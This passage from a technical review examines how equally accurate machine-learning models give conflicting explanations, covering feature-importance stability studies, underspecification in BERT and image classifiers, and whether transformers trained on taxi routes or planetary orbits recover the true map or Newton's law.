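On the threshold data, the elastic net predicts worst, but it selects the right variables at least as often as any other model and ranks them almost as well as the best model does. Noise can't explain its lower accuracy, because the noise is the same for all the models. In the threshold formula, an input has no effect below zero and a linear effect above it. The best straight line captures about 73% of the variation from each term. Because it loses the same share of every term, the inputs stay in the same order of importance.

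A linear model captures nothing from the product of two independent inputs that average zero. The elastic net therefore predicts no better than guessing the average outcome, and its selections are about as good as random ones. Accuracy matters a great deal in this case, mainly because low accuracy shows that the model has missed the relation altogether. Even on products, though, accuracy is only loosely tied to how many of the right variables a model selects. XGBoost has less than half the R² of TabPFN-3 but selects nearly as many of them.

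An analyst who wants to know which variables matter can therefore sometimes use a model that is clearly less accurate than the best one. But the same model would describe the shape of the effects poorly. For example, on the threshold data, the elastic net would wrongly predict that raising an input from −2 to −1 changes the outcome.

All the inputs in this experiment follow normal distributions, and the largest training sets have 1,000 cases. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also warn that when they refitted a boosted tree with fewer inputs, they reused the settings chosen for the full model. This probably hurt the trees most in the tests of marginal importance, where a model tuned for 10 or 50 inputs had to predict from one.

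### Correlated inputs change the target as well as the estimate

Other simulations suggest that when inputs are correlated, getting their importance right depends on the explanation method. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) compares linear models, random forests and neural networks on a problem with a known answer. The estimated importances were correct for every feature and model type when the inputs were independent, but when two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling either of them without restriction gave the wrong importance.

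This happens because the true value in this test is based on what an input adds once the others are known, and correlation lowers it. For an input with variance 1 and a slope of 1 in a linear formula, the true value is $2(1-\rho^2)$, which is 2 when the inputs are independent and 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9. Free shuffling gives 2 in both cases, even for a perfect model. Two methods that generate replacement values consistent with the other inputs came close to the true value for the linear models and neural networks, but their estimates for the random forests varied more.

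Boosted trees have a further problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that when several features are correlated, the one the first trees happen to use gains a lasting advantage. Once a tree has used that feature, later trees have less of the shared signal left to learn, and what remains tends to favour the same feature again.

One test used five features with correlations of 0.9 and equal true importance. In a single model, the top feature's share of SHAP importance kept growing as the number of trees increased. The share stayed level when the same total number of trees was spread over independently trained models and the attributions were averaged. A model with about 15,000 trees also gave the least reproducible rankings of any approach tested, so making a model bigger can make its explanation more arbitrary.

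Caraker and colleagues chose to define "true" importance by giving equal credit to the features within each correlated group. They describe their accuracy score as agreement with that choice, not as recovery of a uniquely identifiable truth. If an analyst instead asked what each feature adds to the other four, the correct values for all five would be much smaller.

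## How much do equally accurate models disagree on real data?

Researchers who work with real data have no known formula to score explanations against, so they compare explanations with one another. Some studies measure how much different models of the same data disagree. Others retrain one kind of model on slightly different data and measure how much its explanation changes.

When two models' explanations disagree, at least one must be wrong if both are supposed to answer the same question about the data. If they name different top inputs in 40% of cases, their average error rate is therefore at least 20%. Disagreement also limits how accurate whole rankings can be. If two rankings have a correlation of $\rho$, the worse one can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the true ranking. This limit is 0.71 when the two rankings are uncorrelated and 0.87 when $\rho$ is 0.5, so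 two rankings that agree only moderately could still both be close to the truth.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found an example in data on 236 bees of nine known species. They ran a clustering algorithm, which sorts cases into groups without seeing the labels, on repeated random subsets of the bees. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give, the groups from different runs matched each other at 0.993 but matched the species at only 0.472, so the algorithm was making nearly the same mistakes every time.

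### How stable are importance rankings?

The study by Gan and colleagues is mostly about rankings of inputs by importance. It covers 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, including gene measurements from 71 samples and comment counts for 52,397 blog posts. They split each dataset at random 100 times, each time training on 70% of the cases and testing on the other 30%.

The main results compare 13 methods of ranking the inputs, based on six kinds of model: two linear models, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. Some methods use what the model provides, such as the size of its coefficients. Others use SHAP, shuffle one input at a time, or trace a network's output back to its inputs.

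Gan and colleagues compared two rankings by computing the share of inputs that appeared in both top-one lists, then in both top-two lists, and so on up to the top ten. The average of the ten shares was the score. If the rankings had only three inputs, such as A, B, C and B, A, C, the shares would be 0, 1 and 1, and the score would be 0.67.

Scores varied widely between datasets and between methods. Penalised logistic regression scored 0.81 on one genetic dataset, PANCAN, and 0.22 on another, DNase. On DNase, shuffling the inputs of a random forest gave a score above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. The forest could have scored this high without finding the right inputs. When a forest has very many inputs, shuffling one often leaves the accuracy unchanged, and if the software lists tied inputs in column order, the top ten will look stable. Across all the datasets, random forests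 gave the most stable rankings on average, while neural networks and SHAP gave the least stable.

Different methods agreed even less. In classification, most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Many of these pairs differ in both the model and the definition of importance, so the Rashomon effect doesn't fully explain the low scores. The two linear models can be compared more directly because both rank inputs by the size of their coefficients. They predicted the same class for 92% of test cases, but their rankings scored only 0.34.

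These scores include agreement by chance. Two random rankings of $p$ inputs would score $5.5/p$ on average, if there are at least ten inputs. This is 0.34 for the 16 inputs in a dataset of dry beans, but practically zero for the 13,244 genes in PANCAN. Rankings were more stable in regression than in classification, perhaps partly because several of the regression datasets have few inputs.

The resampling also makes the rankings look more stable than they would be on new data. Two random samples that each contain 70% of the data share, on average, 70% of their cases. If two research teams each collected their own data, their datasets would share no cases, so their rankings would probably differ more.

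### Does higher accuracy make explanations more stable?

Gan and colleagues conclude that a method's accuracy isn't associated with the stability of its rankings. Within each dataset, they tested whether the more accurate methods had more stable rankings. The relation was significant in two of the 13 classification datasets and two of the 13 regression datasets. In one of these four, the riboflavin data, it arose because the neural networks had almost no accuracy and almost no stability. Gan and colleagues also tested whether each method's rankings were more stable on the datasets where it predicted better, and found no significant relation for any method.

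The first result is good evidence that an analyst can't find the most stable explanation by choosing the most accurate model. It is less clear how strongly accuracy and stability are related, because the 13 methods come from only six models. For example, three of the rankings come from the same random forest, so they can differ in stability but not in accuracy.

The second result is weaker. With 13 datasets and a correction for testing 13 methods, a correlation had to reach about 0.74 to count as significant. In regression, the fitted slopes all appeared to be positive, so there could be a moderate association that the study was too small to detect. However, the slopes aren't 13 independent pieces of evidence, because the methods share the same datasets.

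An earlier study, Liu and Udell's *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020), had found that explanations improve with accuracy. Liu and Udell used 25 two-class datasets and eight combinations of model and explanation method. They kept the test set fixed and lowered each model's accuracy by training it on smaller and smaller parts of the training set. At each size, they refitted the models on 200 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement).

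Liu and Udell measured how consistently the models ordered pairs of inputs, with more weight on the top ranks, and how often the most common top three appeared. They use the second number as an upper bound on the chance of obtaining the true ranking, since the true ranking can't appear more often than the most common one. But the bound can be very loose, because a procedure that gives the same wrong top three every time has a bound of 100%.

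Both measures rose with accuracy, on average and within individual datasets. The best results came from boosted trees explained with SHAP when accuracy was low, and from the coefficients of a logistic regression when it was high. Liu and Udell therefore suggest using a simpler method if several are accurate.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Liu and Udell's experiment, the less accurate models had less training data, which makes both predictions and explanations worse. Gan and colleagues always trained on 70% of a dataset, so the differences in accuracy came from the choice of method or dataset.

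An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose $y = 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus noise, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1. We fit one linear regression to a sample and another to a fresh sample of the same size, then check whether the two regressions rank the inputs in the same order.

| Variance of the noise | Training cases | R² on new cases | Chance that the two rankings agree |
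|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.37 | 64% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 97% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.13 | over 99.9% |

Reducing the training data from 1,000 cases to 100 lowers both accuracy and stability, as in Liu and Udell's experiment, but the drop in accuracy is tiny and the drop in stability is large. The third dataset is noisy but large, so it has by far the lowest accuracy and the most stable ranking. A comparison across datasets like these could find no relation between accuracy and stability, or even a negative one.

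*Can we Agree?* tested the effect of sample size on five public datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, credit, reoffending and student performance. For each dataset, Poiret and colleagues selected the three best models, trained them on samples that doubled in size from 16 cases, and compared their SHAP importances with a consensus. In the heart disease, diabetes and reoffending data, agreement with the consensus rose with sample size, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.88. Below about 128 cases, the explanations varied too much to be useful.

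Part of that rise was unavoidable because the consensus was the average explanation of the same models at the largest sample size. The other two datasets showed no significant trend. The credit models predicted barely better than chance at any sample size, and the student models agreed almost from the start. Some models of the diabetes data also agreed at very small sample sizes, when they still predicted poorly.

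An analyst who raises accuracy by collecting more data can expect more stable explanations. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, alignment with the truth also rose with accuracy. Higher accuracy is a much weaker reason to trust an explanation when comparing different methods or datasets. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) similarly finds that whether explanations match their models depends less on accuracy than on how complicated the models' decision boundaries are.

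### Two groups or one continuous range?

*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) reports that when equally accurate models disagree, their explanations fall into a few distinct types rather than varying gradually. The study used measurements of 569 breast tumours and the COMPAS records of about 7,200 criminal defendants. For each of ten splits of each dataset, Bensmail fitted 1,000 logistic regressions with penalty settings from 0.01 to 100. He computed each input's average SHAP importance for each model, then used a clustering algorithm to group the 1,000 explanations.

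Bensmail found two groups of models in every split of both datasets. Average accuracy was 96–98% on the tumour data and 68–70% on the defendant data, and hardly differed between the groups. When the penalty was held fixed, there was only one group. Bensmail concludes that models with the same accuracy can use different mechanisms, and that an average over them may describe a model that doesn't exist.

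The way the method prepares the explanations could produce two groups by itself. According to its formula, it subtracts the average explanation from each one and then scales the result to length 1. The purpose is to remove differences in overall size and keep only relative importance. But suppose that a stronger penalty shrinks the importance of two inputs in proportion, so that the first always matters three times as much as the second:

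| Importance of the two inputs | After subtracting the average (2.1, 0.7) | After scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| 2.4, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.32 |
| 1.8, 0.6 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.95, −0.32 |
| 1.2, 0.4 | −0.9, −0.3 | −0.95, −0.32 |

All four models give the same relative importances, but their scaled explanations form two opposite groups. This happens to any set of explanations that lie along a straight line, however evenly they are spread. If they lie along a gentle curve, the groups are less perfect but still clear.

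Elsewhere, the paper mentions the scaling but not the subtraction. Even without either step, its test for separate groups is too lenient. The test uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points are much closer to their own group than to the next one and near 0 when the groups overlap. Bensmail accepts two groups if the score is at least 0.25, but points spread evenly along a line and split in the middle would score about 0.63. The paper's scores were 0.73 to 0.91, which could come from real groups or from a continuous range that the scaling has pulled apart. Bensmail's plots of the tumour explanations show a smooth arc. The average of points on an arc lies off the arc, so finding no model that matches the average explanation isn't evidence of separate groups either.

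The penalty settings are also hard to explain. Both groups in each split cover nearly the whole range of settings, which Bensmail takes as evidence that the penalty doesn't determine the group. But only the penalty changes within a split, as in Bensmail's gene study, so two models with the same setting must have the same explanation and belong to the same group. Either something else varied between the runs, or the recorded settings don't match the models.

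Bensmail included a control using synthetic data with uncorrelated inputs and labels that follow a known linear rule with noise. It gave one group when the penalty was fixed and several when it varied. Bensmail infers that models can have multiple explanations even without correlated inputs. But if the penalty mainly shrinks all the importances together, that shrinkage would produce groups here too. The single group at a fixed penalty is less informative than it seems, because the 1,000 runs repeat the same calculation on the same data.

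The models differ, whether or not they form two groups. In one split of the tumour data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each group. For one patient with a malignant tumour, the first gave a 72% probability of malignancy and the second gave 4%. In another split, the largest difference for any patient was about 5 percentage points.

### Models that make the same predictions

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The team trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles. They kept the networks with accuracy within 5% of the best, then compared explanations for cases where two networks predicted the same class.

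The distances between explanations varied widely in most comparisons. They also depended on the measure, since comparing the most important features generally gave very different results from comparing all the attributions numerically. Neither measure consistently showed more disagreement.

Müller and colleagues also found that LIME and a sampling version of SHAP can give different explanations of the same network when run twice. Both methods estimate attributions from random variations of a case, and the software's default number of variations was too low for many of the networks. The team used 300 in the main comparison. Researchers who rely on the defaults could mistake this sampling error for a difference between models.

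Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used SHAP to explain the predictions of four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The comparison included only cases for which all five models predicted the same class, which were 68% of the test cases on average. The resulting 93,510 pairs of feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation was below 0.5 for 35.4% of the pairs and below 0.3 for 18.0%.

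The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In census data on income, for example, the boosted trees mainly used marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression mainly used years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign in the explanation of the logistic regression but perhaps not in the explanation of the boosted trees.

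These models weren't quite equally accurate, however. The logistic regression averaged 79.2% and the tree ensembles 81.8–82.7%, so an analyst with a large test set could often have ruled out the logistic regression. Models that predicted the same outcome could also give it different probabilities. If one model gives a defendant a 51% risk of reoffending and another gives 99%, both predict reoffending, but we would expect their explanations to differ.

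Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement and that random variation in training plays no part, since boosted trees trained with two different random seeds gave identical rankings. But XGBoost, the software used for this test, makes no random choices during training with its default settings, so both seeds probably produced the same model. Neural networks, which do depend on the seed, disagreed with each other much more. In a smaller comparison, 34.4% of neural network pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of tree model pairs.

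The paper also proves that if the true relation includes an interaction between inputs, the gap between trees and linear models will persist as the data grow. A curved relation can have the same effect, because a linear model can't fit that either.

### Why there is no single rate of disagreement

How much models disagree depends on how disagreement is measured. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models that use 47 inputs to predict how goods travel. When all 47 inputs were ranked by importance, a linear model was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92 between training runs, against 0.76–0.79 for tree ensembles. But most of the inputs hardly matter, and the tree ensembles ranked those almost at random. For the top five inputs, the tree ensembles were the most stable. Two runs usually shared four or five of them, while two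 runs of a neural network typically shared only two or three.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. A ranking counted as unstable if retraining reversed the order of features more than 10% of the time. The true share may be higher, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at that threshold.

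They also prove that some instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. If some good models rely more on one feature and others rely more on its near-copy, a feature ranking that is correct for each model has to change from model to model. A single ranking for all the models must either be wrong for some of them or tie the two features.

| Study | Data | What the researchers held equal | Measure | Result |
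|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Udell | 25 datasets | Test set; they varied accuracy through the amount of training data | Consistency of rankings and of the top three | Both rise with accuracy |
| Müller and colleagues | 4 datasets | Network design and training data; accuracy within 5% of the best | Overlap of top features, and numerical distance | Wide range, depending on the measure |
| *Can we Agree?* | 5 datasets | The three best models for each dataset | Similarity to a consensus | Rises with sample size in 3 of 5 |
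| Gan and colleagues | 26 datasets | Training and test splits | Overlap of the top ten | Mostly 0.2–0.3 between methods in classification |
| Bensmail | 2 datasets | Type of model and split; accuracy nearly equal | Number of groups of explanations | 2 in every split if the penalty varies, 1 if it is fixed |
| Thackshanaramana | 24 datasets | Predicted class | Correlation of SHAP rankings | Below 0.5 for 35.4% of pairs |
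| Caraker and colleagues | 77 datasets | Training data and type of model | Reversals on retraining | Unstable in 68% of datasets |
| *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* | 1 dataset | Accuracy within 4 points | Overlap of the top five between runs | From 0.38 for a neural network to 0.80 for boosted trees |

We can't average these results into one rate, because the 68% is a share of datasets and the 35.4% is a share of pairs of rankings. A dataset can count as unstable even if most of its features keep their order.

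Even within Thackshanaramana's study, the rate of disagreement varies widely with the measure and the dataset. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common, but 76.8% differed in at least one of the three. The share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5 was under 20% for a banknote dataset with four inputs and above 60% for a text dataset with 856. Spieker and colleagues found that SHAP's top feature seldom differed, but they compared only closely related tree ensembles.

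The datasets aren't a random sample of real problems either. Researchers mostly chose them because they are public and familiar, and several of the studies use the same ones. Müller and Bensmail both use the breast tumour data, and three of the studies in the table use the COMPAS records. A hospital or lender with its own data could find much more or much less disagreement than these studies did.

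## Does the gap appear in deep networks and language models?

Deep networks that work with images, text or long sequences can also predict well while misrepresenting what produced their data, but researchers need other ways to detect it. No single pixel makes a picture show a dog, so an attribution to a pixel can't be right or wrong in the way that an attribution to postcode can be about what drives loan default. Researchers therefore change the conditions and check whether the predictions remain accurate, or they choose a domain whose structure they know exactly, such as a street map, and test how much of it the model has recovered.

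### Stress tests on copies of one model

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that pass the same test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and 39 colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained several copies of each model, usually changing only the random starting weights, and confirmed that the copies scored about the same on the ordinary test. They then ran stress tests, which measure behavior that matters in practice but that the ordinary test leaves out, such as whether a prediction changes when a pronoun changes gender.

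In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. According to the summary *facing failure to generalize*, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the usual test images and 2.4 points on corrupted images that people could still recognise. The two scores weren't correlated, so picking the copy with the best test score wouldn't have helped find a robust one. D'Amour adds that the random seed also affected how sensitive medical imaging models were to camera type. Chest X-ray models that rely on hospital markers have a similar weakness.

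These results prove that the copies compute different functions, but they are weaker evidence of what each copy learned. A classifier can fail on pixelated images because its training set had none.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The team then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

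A model that compared the words in the two sentences but ignored their order would score 0% on such pairs, while tossing a coin would score 50%. The follow-up paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies. One group used sentence structure with some success, while the other used a strategy close to matching words. The second group scored as well as the first on the standard test, so matching words must work for most of the pairs in that test.

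### A route model and its street map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as north or southwest. The models had to predict the next turn and never received a map. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

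The team built three training sets from the same map: shortest routes, shortest routes after randomly altering the street lengths, and random walks. The models did well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the turns they ranked first were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But a model can predict legal moves without tracking the state of the game. Suppose two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal unless the column is full. Picking a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it uses no information about the board.

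Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score is the share of cases in which it does. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations are legal after only one, and distinction recall is the share of these that the model gets right. The team also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

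| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides include at least one. The share of valid rides fell by 30 percentage points, so the model apparently failed on nearly every ride with a detour.

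The team drew the map implied by a model's directions using an algorithm that adds a false street only when no real one fits. Even the model trained on random walks produced a map with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes weren't just random.

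In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use this activity to identify, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They could also predict which intersection a legal turn would lead to in 89.2% of cases, tested on intersections they had not used to fit the predictor.

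Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they also edited the network's activity, replacing the signal for the taxi's current intersection with the signal for one a single turn from the destination. In 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they added the signal for a random intersection. This is good evidence that the model uses the map.

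Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to the model losing track of which intersection it was at. The signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides were very rare in training, where trips typically began nine moves from the destination, compared with a median of 32 for the trips used to draw the implied map. When the team kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Some errors remained, so either the model has other problems or the edit doesn't fully correct this one.

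The compression score is also very strict, because the model fails if it accepts even one continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. With 30 sampled continuations and independent errors, an error rate of 2.3% per continuation would be enough to lower the score to 0.50. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the model's internal activity showed the correct intersection at the end of both routes, but 94 of the pairs failed the test. The spaghetti-like map is therefore partly a failure of model fidelity, because it presents errors in tracking the taxi as errors in the model's map.

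This defence doesn't work for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with altered lengths. The shortest-route model clearly predicts accurately but has poor data fidelity.

This is probably because efficient routes leave out much of what a driver could do. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games recovered the game's structure well, while one trained on championship games did not, even though the two performed similarly on the usual tests.

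### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The network predicted very well, with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach because orbits are smooth, and repeating a planet's last position gives about 0.998, measured against always predicting its average position. But the network's error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

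The team then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Newton's law for two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network had learned Newton's law while predicting orbits, it should have needed few examples to predict forces, but its force predictions were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, the team used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the team replaced the network with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time.

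Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't follow Newton's law. All five samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same network made the predictions for each. If the predictions don't follow any simple formula, the search could return a different formula each time even though the network's behaviour hasn't changed. The comparison also favours the simple method, because it had the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so its mass can't be inferred from positions alone. The team partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data.

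They also gave the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the models' training text surely included Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's design in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

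| Past positions available | How well internal activity predicts the force (R²) | How well it predicts the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With two, it has to work out the force. For a short time step $\Delta$, the next position is approximately

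$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \Delta^2 \vec a(\vec r_t)$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to learn the last term, which is the acceleration due to gravity.

The network with 100 positions also had the lower prediction error, so an analyst choosing by accuracy would pick the network that describes the orbit as an ellipse. That description is true of undisturbed orbits, but it could fail if something pushed the planet off its path. The network with 100 positions would still be using positions from the old ellipse, whereas the network with two would need only two new positions to recover.

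However, Liu and colleagues don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They kept the star's mass fixed, while Vafa and colleagues varied it, and two positions aren't enough to determine the force if the mass is unknown. Liu and colleagues also measured what information the network's activity contains, but didn't test whether the network can use it to learn a new task from a few examples.

### Policies that differ only under new conditions

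The Rashomon effect also occurs in models that choose actions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. The networks learned from the same expert decisions and differed only in their random seeds. The team used software to work out every situation each network can reach, and proved that 82 of the 100 behave identically, so no test on five jobs could tell them apart.

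The team then ranked the ten inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected each network's output. The rankings differed slightly. All the rankings reported in the paper have the same top five inputs, and any two have a correlation of at least 0.85.

When Gross and colleagues increased the number of jobs, five of the identical networks came apart:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
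|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The percentages are each network's probability of completing all its jobs. One input is the number of jobs done so far, which in longer tasks reaches values that never occurred in training. The training data don't determine how a network should respond to those values, which may be why the networks differ. Gross and colleagues don't show that the differences in attributions predict which network will fail, and leave that question to future work.

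### Training a model to have the right explanation

If an accurate model relies on the wrong evidence, developers could try to correct it with explanation-guided learning, which penalises wrong explanations during training. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this approach in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They put pictures of clothing on unrelated photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the type of clothing in 95% of the training images. A second test set assigned the shortcuts at random, so models that relied on them lost accuracy.

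The team compared two ways of using an outline of the clothing during training. One changed the images, for example by also training the model on the clothing with the background removed. The other changed the explanations by penalising attributions that fell outside the outline.

| | Changing the images | Changing the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
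| Effect on the share of attribution inside the outline | Modest gains at best | Average gains of up to 14 points |

Better behaviour therefore didn't reliably bring more plausible explanations, or vice versa. These pictures were constructed so that the clothing determines the correct answer, so a plausible explanation that points to the clothing is also right about the data. A developer who checked only the explanations could wrongly conclude that the penalty had removed the shortcut.

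The penalty acts on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels. A network can apparently lower its gradients outside the outline while still relying on the pixels there. Dembinsky and colleagues checked this reliance directly by showing each model the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing. Training on the clothing alone gave the clearest shift towards the clothing. It worked best for patches and backgrounds, which are easy to remove, and less well for tints, which also colour the clothing.

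Model fidelity didn't follow either result. In one case with a strong patch shortcut, combining all the training methods improved accuracy and plausibility and increased the model's reliance on the clothing, but the explanations became less faithful to the model. They had probably shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour had. Before the correction, an explanation that pointed to the patch was faithful to the model, even though it was wrong about clothing.

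### More than one circuit

Some researchers try to avoid the weaknesses of attributions by finding the circuit, or group of connected units, that carries out a computation inside a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation.

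One such function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from known algorithms instead, more than one matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. So circuits, like attributions, can explain one fixed model in several ways, and here all the explanations pass the usual tests.

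They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation of the taxi model meets that standard, since editing the signal for an intersection changes the next turn as expected. But a successful edit doesn't rule out other explanations of how the model chooses its turns. Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a network with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is hard to know how many others would meet the same standard.

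### Do larger models narrow the gap?

D'Amour argued that models had moved further from copying nature's workings as their predictions improved, although the hope was that they would move closer. Accuracy in vision and language rose because developers searched ever larger families of models, and larger families contain more models that pass the same test in different ways.

Early evidence on model size supports this concern. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 1,000 copies each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases. After allowing for chance variation in the test set, the standard deviation of the error rate across copies was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Training was therefore less reliable for the larger version, but this doesn't show that a typical copy had learned a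 worse account of language.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested language models on seating puzzles. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored much higher than the one with 8 billion on distinction recall (0.57 against 0.23), but only slightly higher on compression (0.25 against 0.18). GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, yet its compression score was 0.21. The highest compression score was 0.53, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model.

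The 2026 experiments don't show a clear benefit from size either. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models with 48 layers each, one about four times as wide as the other. They could identify intersections almost equally well in both models, and streets somewhat better in the wider one (89.2% against 81.9%). But the narrower model succeeded on 77.5% of rides with detours and the wider one on 63.1%, because the wider model lost track of its location about three times as often. Liu and colleagues found that giving a network more numbers to represent each position hardly improved how well it captured which positions were close together, and sometimes made it worse.

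These models are small by current standards, and neither experiment tested the leading language models of 2026. Among these models, training data mattered much more than size. Two of the taxi models had the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters, but Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the one trained on random walks and 17.1% in the one trained on near-shortest routes.

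## When does selecting by accuracy alone cause harm?

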